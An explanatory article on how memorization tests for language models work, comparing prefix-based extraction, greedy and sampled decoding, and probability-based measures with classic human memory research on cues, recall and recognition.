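# Separating what a language model stores from what the prompt supplies in memorization tests

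## How a memorization test works, and where a correct answer can come from

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called the training data, and the model can later reproduce parts of those documents word for word. A memorization test tries to measure how much it reproduces. The tester gives the model some text and checks whether the continuation matches a passage from the training data. Privacy researchers use such tests to judge whether a model could leak somebody's phone number, and lawyers now cite them in copyright cases.

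A match alone doesn't show why the model produced the passage. The model may have stored information specific to that passage, it may have predicted the words from patterns common to many other texts, or the tester's question may have contained them. Most disagreements about how much language models memorize are about how well a test separates these possibilities.

### From prompt to output

Before a model can process text, a program splits the text into *tokens*, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that fifty tokens came to about 25 words on average in one large training set. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called *weights*. A large model has billions of weights, and training adjusts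 them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in the training documents. The finished model has no separate copy of those documents, so whatever it retains of them is stored in the weights.

The *prompt* is the text a user supplies. The model uses the prompt and its weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright and memorization, gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which the most likely token after "once upon a" is probably "time". Another procedure then picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the calculation again, so the output grows one token at a time.

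The method used to pick each token affects a test's results. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output on every run. *Sampling* draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies. Testers can restrict the draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or change the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when high and more lopsided when low. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

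### One test from start to finish

Suppose the invented sentence "The spare key to the boathouse hangs behind the blue barometer in the hall" appeared in one training document and nowhere else. The last five words, "blue barometer in the hall", are the *target*, the training text that the tester tries to recover. The words directly before them are the *prefix*, which serves here as the prompt. The tester runs the model on the prefix with greedy decoding and compares the first five words it generates with the target. An exact match counts as a success. Real tests work the same way with longer passages, commonly fifty tokens of prefix and fifty of target.

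Suppose the model writes "door" instead. The test has failed, and it is easy to see why, since things very often hang behind doors. A yes-or-no result hides how close the target came, though, and for that the tester needs its probability. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the prompt and all earlier target tokens in place:

P(target | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

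The tester can find this number without having the model generate the target. Feeding the complete sentence through the model once gives the probability at each position.

The figures below are made up. They describe two models that differ only in whether their training data included the boathouse sentence. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

| Token | Sentence in training data | Bits | Sentence left out | Bits |
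|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1/4 | 2 | 1/64 | 6 |
| barometer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| in | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| hall | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Whole target | 1/64 | 6 | 1/33,554,432 | 25 |

The columns headed "bits" give the same probabilities as −log₂ of the probability, so bits are added where probabilities would be multiplied. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and a certain outcome has zero bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that the number of bits is the length of the best possible code for the text, given the model's probabilities. Someone who already had the first model and the prefix would need only about six more binary digits to identify the target. With the second model, they would need about 25. On these figures, training on that one sentence shortened the code by 19 bits.

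Both models can fail the greedy test. In the first, "door" might have a probability of 3/8, higher than the 1/4 for "blue", so greedy decoding would pick "door" and miss the target. Sampling from the same model would produce the whole target about once in 64 attempts, with a 79% chance of producing it at least once in a hundred. The second model would need about 34 million attempts on average. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show a real passage that greedy decoding missed because one token ranked second, while sampling produced it 16.2% of the time.

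Longer passages are less probable because each extra token multiplies the passage's probability by another number below one. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a target whose every token has a probability of 90%. The probability of the whole target is about 0.5% at fifty tokens and about 0.0027% at a hundred. A long stretch of ordinary prose therefore reaches a high probability only if something makes the model nearly certain of almost every token.

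### Where the certainty comes from

Suppose a training document contains the line "Dana's ferry booking reference is 7QXK49TZMB2H". The reference has twelve characters, each drawn at random from 26 letters and ten digits, which makes about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, or 62 bits. Knowing grammar or facts about ferries does not help a model predict it. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) remark in *Guess or Recall?* that a model cannot represent random token sequences through its language abilities. If the model completes the line correctly from a prompt that does not contain the reference, it must have learned that string from the training data and stored it in its weights, which is called *item-specific storage*.

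A model can complete a target from *general knowledge*, meaning information in the weights that comes from other text. Suppose a children's story in the training data opens with "Once upon a time". If the tester prompts with the first three words and the model adds the fourth, the test counts a success. The result would be the same if that story were left out of the training data, because thousands of other stories teach the same phrase. General knowledge can also supply longer and less familiar targets. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training document that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits. Although the digits look arbitrary, a model that can do the arithmetic could produce all of them without having trained on that line.

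The answer can also come from the prompt. Suppose the tester writes: "Marta Lindqvist works at Fernhill, whose addresses end in @fernhill.example. Her email address is". The model correctly continues with marta.lindqvist@fernhill.example. The prompt contained every part of the address except the dot between the names. The weights had to supply only the common convention of forming work addresses from first name, dot and surname, so the model would do equally well for an employee who joined after its training ended. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that much of the reported leakage of personal data is of this kind.

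A *cue* is anything in the prompt that helps the model produce the target. Cues can help in two different ways. The email prompt reveals the answer, while the prefix in the boathouse test contains nothing about the barometer and can help only by triggering recall of a stored trace. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

Few real targets come from one source alone. If Marta's address were marta.lindqvist84@fernhill.example, the prompt and the naming habit would still account for everything except the 84. There are a hundred possible two-digit endings, so those two characters carry between six and seven bits of information, and a model that reliably produced them would be drawing on something stored about her. It is therefore often better to ask how much of a target each source supplied than which source it came from.

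The line between item-specific storage and general knowledge is not always clear. A model may well store the exact wording of a software licence because that wording was in its training data. But the licence may appear on many thousands of web pages, and removing one of them from the data would change almost nothing, which is also true of general knowledge. Whether the stored wording counts as item-specific depends on whether "this particular text" means one copy or the string of words, and a tester has to decide that beforehand.

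### Stored without being "memorized"

A model's weights hold both item-specific information and general knowledge. Morris and colleagues separate what a model contains about a specific dataset from what it contains about the process that generates such data, and they call only the first "unintended memorization". Under this definition, a model that has not memorized a document may still store what the document said and be able to state it. For example, if forty news articles name a man's employer, a model can learn the answer from them without retaining any trace of a forty-first article that says the same thing.

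A failed test is weak evidence for a different reason. A model's weights can store text that a given prompt does not elicit. *The Files are in the Computer* loosely compares this to Google Books. Google's database holds complete images of the scanned pages, but searchers see only snippets, and Google permanently hides one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. The essay likens the hidden pages to text that a model has memorized but never outputs.

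People also dispute what a successful test proves. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues take the extraction of a training passage as evidence that the passage is inside the model. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues object in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that such reconstructions depend on what the user supplies, including the specificity of the prompt and the prior information in it, so a successful reconstruction does not by itself establish that the model holds a copy. They are concerned with "copy" as a legal term, and they may be right about that. Counting bits answers much of the narrower technical question, because whatever the prompt and chance cannot account for has to come from the weights, the model's only other source. The weights must supply nearly all of Dana's booking reference, but little more than a naming habit for Marta's plain address.

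### Two measures and one troublesome word

Most of the literature reports one of two measures, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines both. *Discoverable memorization* means that the model produces a target when the tester prompts it with the text that precedes the target in the training data, so the tester needs that data. *Extractable memorization* means that someone without the training data can build a prompt that makes the model produce the target.

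Papers also use "extractable" in other senses. Carlini, Lee and colleagues had earlier applied it to the true-prefix test, calling a string "extractable with k tokens of context". Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, likewise call a target "k-extractable" when it is discoverable. The survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, renames this "k-discoverable" to avoid confusion. Another survey, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, classifies it as a stricter form of extractable memorization, although the prompt comes directly from the training data. Luo and colleagues use the word only for personal data that appears after a generic request, such as one for a list of phone numbers. The newest and most demanding definition is in Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues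 (2026), *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, which requires both evidence that general predictability does not explain the output and near-certain generation within a realistic number of attempts. Two papers can therefore report different "extractable" rates for the same model simply because they define the word differently.

### What rides on the difference

Suppose a company announces that its model is private because a test recovered almost no customer records. If the testers used short, generic prompts, the records may still be in the weights, and anyone who knows how a record begins could extract it. Now suppose a critic recovers hundreds of customers' email addresses by typing in their names. If the model predicts addresses equally well for people who were never in the training data, the critic has shown only that it can apply a naming convention. The company's figure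 may be too low and the critic's too high, even if both ran their tests correctly.

Claims that a model has forgotten something raise the same problem. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information. If the model stops completing a passage afterwards, the passage may be gone, or it may still be stored but no longer retrieved by the old prompt. If the model still completes the passage, the unlearning may have failed, and the developer would repeat it. But the model may instead be working the words out from general knowledge that nobody set out to remove, in which case the developer would widen the removal to related text. Or the tester may have supplied the words in the prompt, in which case the developer would leave the model alone and rewrite the test.

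## What psychologists learned about cues, recall and recognition

Psychologists faced the same problem with people long before language models existed. A person who cannot recall a word may no longer have it in memory, or may only need a better hint. A correct answer may come from memory, a guess or the hint itself. Over about a century, experimenters developed ways to tell these cases apart, and several of these methods apply to language models with little change.

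### How much help each test gives

Most of the classic experiments use lists of ordinary words, because the experimenter then knows exactly what each person studied and can score every answer as right or wrong. In *free recall*, the person writes down as many words from the list as possible, in any order. The experimenter supplies only the instruction to recall that particular list. In *cued recall*, the experimenter adds a hint for each word, such as its category or the word that stood beside it on the list, and the person still has to produce the word. In a *recognition test*, the experimenter shows words from the list mixed with new ones, and the person only has to say which were on the list.

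A correct answer is weaker evidence of memory when the test gives more help. Someone who writes "cinnamon" on a blank sheet has picked it from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 words, which would be nearly 16 bits of information if all the words were equally likely. Someone who writes it under the heading "spices" has picked it from a few dozen words, or about five bits. Ticking "cinnamon" on a sheet where half the words come from the studied list gives at most one bit, because a guess would be right half the time.

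Experiments by Endel Tulving, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, showed that recognition tests do not detect everything that recall tests detect, even though people usually score higher on recognition. The tests therefore do not form a single scale from hard to easy.

### Available but not accessible

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, asked what happens to words that people fail to recall just after hearing them. They tested high-school students in and around Toronto and analysed the answers of 929. The students heard a tape recording of 12, 24 or 48 words arranged by category, with one, two or four words in each. One list had "cow" and "rat" under four-footed animals, and "bomb" and "cannon" under weapons. The students knew they had to remember the words and could ignore the category names.

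After the list ended, half the students in every class received a booklet of blank lines, and the other half received one with the category names printed in it. Until then, everyone in the class had heard the same tape under the same conditions, so on average the two halves had the same words in memory, and a difference in their scores had to come from retrieval.

Students given the category names recalled more words from all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. The gap was widest for the list of 48 words from 48 different categories. Students recalled about 16 of those words without the names and about 35 with them, a gain of 126%. Everyone then took a second test with the names in view. On eight of the nine lists, students who had first been tested without the names recalled significantly more words than before, though they never quite caught up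 with students who had the names from the start.

Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that information can be *available* (in memory) without being *accessible* (retrievable with the cues at hand). A recall test measures accessibility, and they warned against using it to infer what is available. Accessibility can change even when the instruction stays the same. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment by Tulving in which people recalled the same list three times in a row, and only about half the words came up all three times.

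The category names helped students remember words from categories they would otherwise have missed, but didn't help them remember more words from each category. On lists with more than one word per category, students who remembered any word from a category remembered 2.32 of its words on average, whether or not they had the names.

Students given the category names could have guessed some words they had forgotten, such as "cow" for four-footed animals, but guessing would explain little of their advantage. Tulving and Pearlstone used norms, which are tables of the examples people give for a category when they have not studied a list, to leave out the most popular example in most categories and to estimate how many guesses would be correct. On the 24-word list with four words per category, students with the names wrote 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than students without them. The average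 word on that list had a 5.2% chance of coming up in the norms, so guessing would have made only 0.16 of those extra words correct. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words, more than ten times as many.

The norms show how often the cue "weapons" produces the answer when nobody has stored it. Somebody would need to measure the same rate for the prompt used to elicit Marta Lindqvist's email address.

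### What makes a cue work

Tulving came to believe that the category names worked because they had been on the tape with the words. In 1973 he and Donald Thomson set out the principle of *encoding specificity*. The way a person takes in an item determines what gets stored, and "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective". Hannon and Craik (2001) explain in *Encoding specificity revisited* that a cue helps only if its information became part of the memory when the person first met the item. Someone who took in "bridge" as an engineering structure will get little help from the hint "a card game".

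A strong everyday association does not make up for a cue's absence during study. In related experiments, people studied words beside weakly related partners and later recalled the words much better when they saw those partners again. When the cue was instead the word's strongest everyday associate, which they had not seen during study, they recalled the words no better than with no cue.

### Recalling words without recognizing them

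To test the principle, Tulving and Thomson had people study pairs such as whisky–WATER and remember the word in capitals. Its partner suggested a particular sense of the word, here something to drink. The participants then saw a new word that suggested a different sense, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind. Many wrote "water". Next they circled any of their answers that they had studied earlier, but they recognized only 24% of the studied words they had written. When they finally saw the original partners again, they recalled 63% of the words in capitals.

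People failed to recognize words in their own handwriting and then recalled them from a hint, which psychologists call *recognition failure of recallable words*. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only the targets that people happened to write down and the 63% covers all of them.

An earlier experiment avoids that difficulty. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had sixteen students learn 48 pairs such as TOOTH–ACHE and AIR–PORT until they could supply the second word of every pair from the first, twice in a row. They then received a sheet of 96 words and ticked the second words they had just learned, with no time limit. On average they failed to recognize 4.6 of the 48 words, though they had recalled all of them shortly before.

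Tulving also controlled for guessing. Half the students learned the same first words with different endings, such as TOOTH–PICK and AIR–CRAFT. All sixteen took the same recognition test, so the words one group had learned were new to the other. On average, each student wrongly ticked fewer than one new word.

A student who had learned "ache" as the end of "toothache" could recall it more easily when given "tooth" than recognize it when shown "ache" alone. Tulving argued that recall cannot beat recognition when both tests supply the same cues, and he was confident that printing "tooth" beside "ache" in the recognition test would have removed recall's advantage. Recognition can therefore be harder than recall, because an item without its context is sometimes a worse cue than the context without the item.

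How often people fail to recognize a word they can recall depends on the word. In Tulving and Thomson's data, people recognized "queen" more than half the time, and nobody recognized "cold" or "water". Hannon and Craik tested whether the failures come from a change of sense between study and test. They varied whether the study partner and the later word were similar in meaning to the target, as "lady" is to "woman", or contrasted with it, as "man" does. When the relation was the same both times, people recognized 46% or 53% of the targets they had written down. The figure was 32% when the relation changed from contrast to similarity, and 46% when it changed from similarity to contrast. A change of sense therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Experiments with names also suggest that ambiguity matters. People often fail to recognize a common surname such as Cooper that they can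 recall from a cue, but this almost never happens with a unique one such as Kierkegaard (1.4%).

A correct answer in cued recall can owe more to the cue than the score suggests. The Psychonomic Society's *Fickle memory!* describes experiments by Ozubko and colleagues (2021) in which people studied 24 words and later recalled them, either freely or from cues such as "princess" for "king". After producing each word, they judged whether it had been on the list. They rejected their own correct answers more often after cued recall than after free recall. Recordings of brain activity linked these rejected answers to *semantic priming*, in which one word brings a related word to mind without any feeling of having studied it.

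### When extra cues lower recall

More cues do not always help people recall more words, so an experimenter cannot find everything a person remembers by adding cues until no more words come out. In 1968 Norman Slamecka gave people some of the studied words at the test and asked them to recall the rest. If the words on a list are linked in memory, each word provided should help people recall the others. But people who received part of the list recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who received none of it. This is called the *part-list cuing* effect.

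Slamecka took the result to mean that people store the words of a list separately. *Reexamination of trace storage in free recall* (1975) reports evidence against this. People sorted 84 unrelated words into 28 groups of three, then recalled them without cues, with two words from the same group as a cue, or with two randomly paired words as a cue. The results strongly supported the view that people store the words in groups and that suitable cues can restore access to a group.

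Recall depends on which words the experimenter returns as cues and how many. Returning one word from each category usually improves recall of a categorized list, but returning several from each can undo some of the benefit. Later experiments found that part-list cues can lower recall, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending partly on how people studied the list. Psychologists still disagree about why cues can lower recall. Some propose that the returned words disrupt the order in which a person would have searched for the others, while some propose that they inhibit the others directly. Under either explanation, a person may have stored more than they recall when given many cues.

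### Removing what the cue supplies

The simplest way to measure how much a cue reveals is to show it to people who never studied the list. If a fifth of them answer "cow" to "four-footed animals", that is the baseline for the word, and only a higher rate among people who studied the list is evidence of memory. Tulving and Pearlstone's norms served as this kind of control.

A control group sometimes needs to have studied related material, because people can recall words that were never on the list they studied. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, gave people lists of twelve related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that left out the word connecting them, in this case "sleep". People recalled the missing words 40% of the time and later recognized them with high confidence. In a second experiment with more lists, they recalled the missing words 55% of the time.

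If "sleep" had been on the list, an experimenter would have counted all those answers as memories of the word. People who had studied no list would rarely write "sleep" on a blank sheet, so comparing against them would not have exposed the mistake. The right control group studies the same list with only that word left out.

Recognition tests need a correction for guessing too. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) note that a person who does not know an item at all may still choose the right answer by chance. Experimenters therefore record both the hit rate H, which is the share of old items that the person calls old, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of new items that the person calls old.

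The classical correction assumes that a person either remembers an item or does not, and guesses in the second case. Let p be the share of old items the person remembers. The person calls all of these old, and also calls some of the others old, at the same rate F as for new items:

H = p + (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the correction for guessing:

p = (H − F) / (1 − F)

A person with 80% hits and 30% false alarms scores (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 0.71. On this account, the person remembers 71% of the old items, and the other nine percentage points of hits come from guessing.

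*Signal detection theory* drops the assumption that memory is all or nothing. Every item, old or new, feels familiar to some degree, and old items feel more familiar on average. The person calls an item old whenever its familiarity is above a personal threshold. In the simplest version, familiarity follows a bell curve for new items and another of the same width for old items, and the measure of memory is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

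d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 gives zero, higher proportions give positive values and lower ones give negative values. For the same person, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.37. If the hit and false-alarm rates are equal, d′ is zero and the person cannot tell old items from new.

The two measures can give different results for who remembers more. The people in this invented example all have the same d′ and differ only in how readily they call an item old.

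| Readiness to answer "old" | False alarms F | Hits H | Corrected for guessing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.37 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.37 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.37 |

The boldest person seems to remember far more than the most cautious under the guessing correction, but their memories are equally good when measured by d′. Experimenters can test the two accounts by getting people to answer more or less readily and plotting H against F. The all-or-nothing account predicts a straight line, while signal detection predicts a curve. Recognition experiments usually produce a curve. The choice matters less when false alarms are rare. In Tulving's experiment with the word pairs, the average student had 90% hits and about 2% false alarms, and the guessing correction leaves the score at 90%.

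### Traces that neither recall nor recognition detects

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first experimental study of memory in 1885, used a measure that works even when a person recalls nothing. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them perfectly, waited, and then timed how long he needed to learn them again. The *savings* are the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed:

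savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

If a list took 1,000 seconds to learn and 660 seconds to relearn a day later, the savings would be 34%. Ebbinghaus found savings of about 58% after twenty minutes, about 34% after a day and about 21% after a month.

A person might also relearn a list faster through general practice at learning lists. In work published in 1978, Thomas Nelson had people learn pairs of numbers and words and tested them again weeks later. He picked out the pairs they could neither recall nor recognize. They relearned these more easily than comparable new pairs, so something specific to the old pairs must have remained in memory. The comparison with new pairs is essential because relearning shows people the whole answer, which they would eventually learn even if no trace were left.

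Savings, the reduction in time or trials needed to relearn something, show that a memory trace exists but are weak evidence of what a person can recall unaided. For example, a person who could relearn a phone number in 20% less time than it first took still cannot dial it from memory before relearning it.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

The distinction between available and accessible information applies almost unchanged to language models, because their weights can hold text that a given prompt does not elicit. Encoding specificity also has a fairly close counterpart. In training, the target came directly after its prefix, so the prefix is like the partner word in a studied pair. A question about the passage is more like "lake" as a cue for "water", which is related to the target but was absent during learning.

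The controls used with people also apply to models. Testing whether a model recognizes a text requires knowing its false-alarm rate on texts it has not seen. There is less reason to expect part-list cuing to affect models as it affects people, because its explanations concern how people search their memories, and a model has no plan for recalling a list that a few extra words could disrupt.

Recall experiments and memorization tests differ in their instructions. Tulving's students knew they were supposed to remember a particular list, and many of them would have held back a word that came to mind but did not seem to belong to it. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988) distinguish direct tests, which refer to an earlier experience, from indirect ones, which measure its effect on some other task. The usual memorization test is indirect, because the model only continues a text. The task does not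 refer to a particular list or rule out a likely continuation that was absent from the training data. General knowledge can therefore be mistaken for memory more easily than in a recall experiment.

Language models are much easier to test than people in other respects. *Retrieval as a Memory Modifier* (Bjork, 1975) argues that recalling an item changes the memory of it. Tulving and Pearlstone left their second test out of the main analysis because the first might have altered what students had in memory, and they needed 18 separate groups to compare their conditions. Running a prompt through a language model does not change its weights, so one model can take thousands of tests, as long as each starts with a fresh prompt so that earlier answers do not serve as cues. For tests that do change the weights, such as measuring how quickly a model relearns something after unlearning, the tester can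 work on a copy and keep the original.

A developer can also train a second model on the same data with one item left out. This kind of control is needed because of Roediger and McDermott's result, but in human studies it has to be a different person, whose memory differs in many other ways. The main obstacle with models is that training a large one again for each target is far too expensive. Two training runs also differ slightly by chance, so comparing a single pair of models can be misleading.

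Finally, Nelson had to reteach people the word pairs to find out that some memory of the pairs remained. A tester who can see a model's probabilities can detect a weak trace without retraining the model, as with the boathouse sentence.

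## Tests that prompt with the true preceding text

Most published memorization rates come from tests like the one illustrated by the boathouse sentence, which use the true prefix as the prompt. If encoding specificity holds for models, that prefix should be an excellent cue. But the beginning of a document also helps someone who has never seen it guess how it continues, so the success rate depends on how much text the tester supplies. It also depends on how the model picks tokens and how strictly the tester compares the output with the target.

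### The definition and the usual settings

Nasr and colleagues give discoverable memorization a one-line formal definition. Let p be a prefix, x the target that follows it and Gen(p) the text that the model generates from p. Then:

x is discoverably memorized if Gen(p) = x

A published rate is the share of tested targets for which this holds. The definition doesn't specify the lengths or the decoding method. Most testers use a 50-token prefix, a 50-token target, greedy decoding and an exact match, so an output with one wrong comma fails. Some use other lengths. Hayes and colleagues note that the developers of Pythia, a family of models built for research, chose 32 tokens for each part.

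The target has to be long because a model can produce a few words of almost any document by chance. Nasr and colleagues looked for accidental overlaps using news articles written after the largest public training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to 50 to be safe. Short targets are much less reliable. Cooper and colleagues found in a test on Wikipedia that a model's success rate on ten-token targets from unseen articles was about a quarter of its rate on articles from its training data.

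### Longer prefixes produce more matches

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues measured how the success rate changes with the length of the prefix. Their largest model had six billion weights and was trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. They took passages of various lengths from the Pile and used the last 50 tokens of each as the target and everything before them as the prefix. The model completed 33% of the targets with 50 tokens of prefix and 65% with 450. The rate rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the prefix length, which works out to about ten percentage points per doubling between these two lengths.

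Neither percentage estimates how much of the Pile the model had memorized. Carlini and colleagues also wanted to study repetition, so they filled the sample with passages that occur many times in the data, some hundreds of times. A random sample would have contained hardly any of these passages. When they drew a random sample, the same model completed the last 50 tokens of thousand-token passages only 7% of the time.

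They named the growth with prefix length the *discoverability phenomenon*. They noted that a company offering a model to the public could make leaks rarer by limiting prompt length, but that an auditor who uses short prompts will miss text the model has stored.

### Better retrieval or an easier guess

That warning to auditors depends on a longer prefix helping the model retrieve stored text. Suppose the model has stored the boathouse sentence, but the prompt is only "hangs behind the", which occurs in many documents. If the prompt also includes the previous paragraph, it matches only one document, and the model can give more probability to the continuation stored from that document.

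A longer prefix can also make the target easier to guess. Suppose the added text mentions that the owner of the house collects old weather instruments. A model will then assign a higher probability to "barometer", whether or not it has stored the document, because the added text narrows what can plausibly follow.

Retrieval and narrowing both predict a rising curve on training text, so testing more training text cannot separate them. The tester needs a control with the same prefix lengths but a target the model cannot have stored. The control can use comparable text that the model never saw, or the same text with a different model whose training data did not include it. If narrowing explains the growth, the curve should rise just as much in the control, whereas if retrieval explains it, the curve should rise only for text the model trained on.

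Carlini and colleagues ran a version of this control by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the targets in the repetition-heavy sample, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. These results are good evidence that the models trained on the Pile had stored much of what they completed, but weaker evidence about the rise from 33% to 65%, because those figures come from a model four times the size of the largest GPT-2. A larger model may make better use of a long prefix even on text it has never seen.

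Cooper and colleagues ran a stronger control in their study of books. They used prefixes of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens with 50-token targets, and counted a success if the model would produce the target at least once per thousand samples on average. One of the models was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024 and trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books. Books3 includes Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and the share of that novel the model could reproduce in pieces rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The share rose much less for other books, and the model failed to reproduce some long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* at any prefix length.

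They then gave the Coates book to Phi 4, a model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. Longer prefixes did not help Phi 4 reproduce Coates's own prose. It reproduced text in only four small areas of the book, all widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. They also tested Llama 3.1 on four books published in 2025, after its training had ended. From the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, it reproduced only the copyright notice and some popular quotations, whatever the prefix length. The most probable of the novel's other 62,000 or so targets had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated.

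For these books, narrowing alone cannot explain the growth. It may still contribute, because a success rate shows only which targets cross a threshold. One chance in a thousand corresponds to about ten bits, so a target passes when the prompt and the weights leave no more than ten bits unaccounted for. Suppose a longer prefix reduces the bits needed for any passage of a novel by 20, whether or not the model has seen it. An unseen target might drop from 73 bits to 53 and still fail, while a partly stored target might drop from 25 bits to five and pass. Only the stored target would raise the success rate, even though the prefix narrowed both equally. A better comparison would record the average reduction in bits at each prefix length. The part due to retrieval would be the reduction on training text minus the reduction on matched unseen text.

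### What greedy decoding misses

Greedy decoding lowers the estimate because a single token that is not the model's first choice is enough to miss the target, as with "door" in the boathouse test. The passage that sampling produced 16.2% of the time had only one such token. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at the first 36 positions, second at the next, and first again at the remaining 13, provided it had the correct text up to that point. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token at the 37th position and then diverged from the target.

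They therefore ask how many attempts someone would need. Let q be the probability that one sampled attempt produces the whole target. An attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For this to be at least p:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p

n × log(1 − q) ≤ log(1 − p)

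The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so dividing by log(1 − q) reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The number of attempts needed is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. With q = 0.162, the first success takes an average of 1/0.162 attempts, or about six. For a 90% chance, the formula gives log(0.1) / log(0.838) = 13.03, so 14 attempts are needed, since 13 give only an 89.95% chance.

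| Probability per attempt (q) | Average attempts to first success | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.162 | 6.2 | 4 | 14 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

A target is *(n, p)-discoverable* if n attempts produce it at least once with probability p or more. This measurement is called probabilistic extraction. It takes no more computation than the greedy test, because a single pass through the model gives q. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by generating a thousand continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

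They then tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, whose employees' messages are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the targets from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling from the 40 most probable tokens could recover at most 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

With unlimited attempts, every target with a probability above zero eventually appears, however small that probability is. The maximum of 9.04% therefore excludes only targets with at least one token outside the top 40. It is a ceiling on what this sampling method can produce, and some of the targets it includes may be merely predictable rather than memorized, so it is not evidence that greedy decoding missed six-sevenths of the memorized emails.

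To measure how often predictable text passes the test, Hayes and colleagues also ran it on 10,000 emails the model had not seen, from a collection assembled in 2007 for research on spam filters. When passing required a 90% chance of producing the text within 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the unseen emails passed. When it required only a 10% chance, the rates at very large numbers of attempts were over 5% and under 1%.

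This supports their view that most of the Enron matches come from memorization, but the unseen emails came from a different collection. Office emails are easier to predict because they repeat signatures, disclaimers and the same colleagues' names. Spam may contain odd spellings and random strings meant to get past filters, which make it harder to predict. Some of the gap between the two rates could therefore come from the difference in the kind of email, and the experiment can't show how much. Unseen Enron emails would have been a better control.

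Greedy decoding can also overstate what ordinary users will see. In the earlier example of a 50-token target with a probability of 90% for every token, greedy decoding would always produce the target, while sampling would produce it only about once in 194 attempts. On the Enron emails, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 sampled attempts before the share of targets with an even chance of appearing came close to the greedy rate. It needed more than 169 attempts before the share of targets nearly certain to appear did so.

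The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can change which of two models looks riskier. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model also trained on the Pile, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of attempts. A developer who compared only the greedy rates would have wrongly picked GPT-Neo as the safer model.

### Near misses that count as failures

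Carlini and colleagues had thought the decoding method made little difference. They compared greedy decoding with *beam search*, which tracks several promising continuations and returns the most probable one it finds. Beam search raised the success rate by slightly under two percentage points on average. But it still returns only one output per prompt, so the test still misses a target that is the model's second most likely continuation.

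Requiring an exact match also lowers the estimate. The same prefix may occur in several training documents with different continuations, and the model may reproduce one the tester was not looking for. For passages repeated 100 times, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected target, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data.

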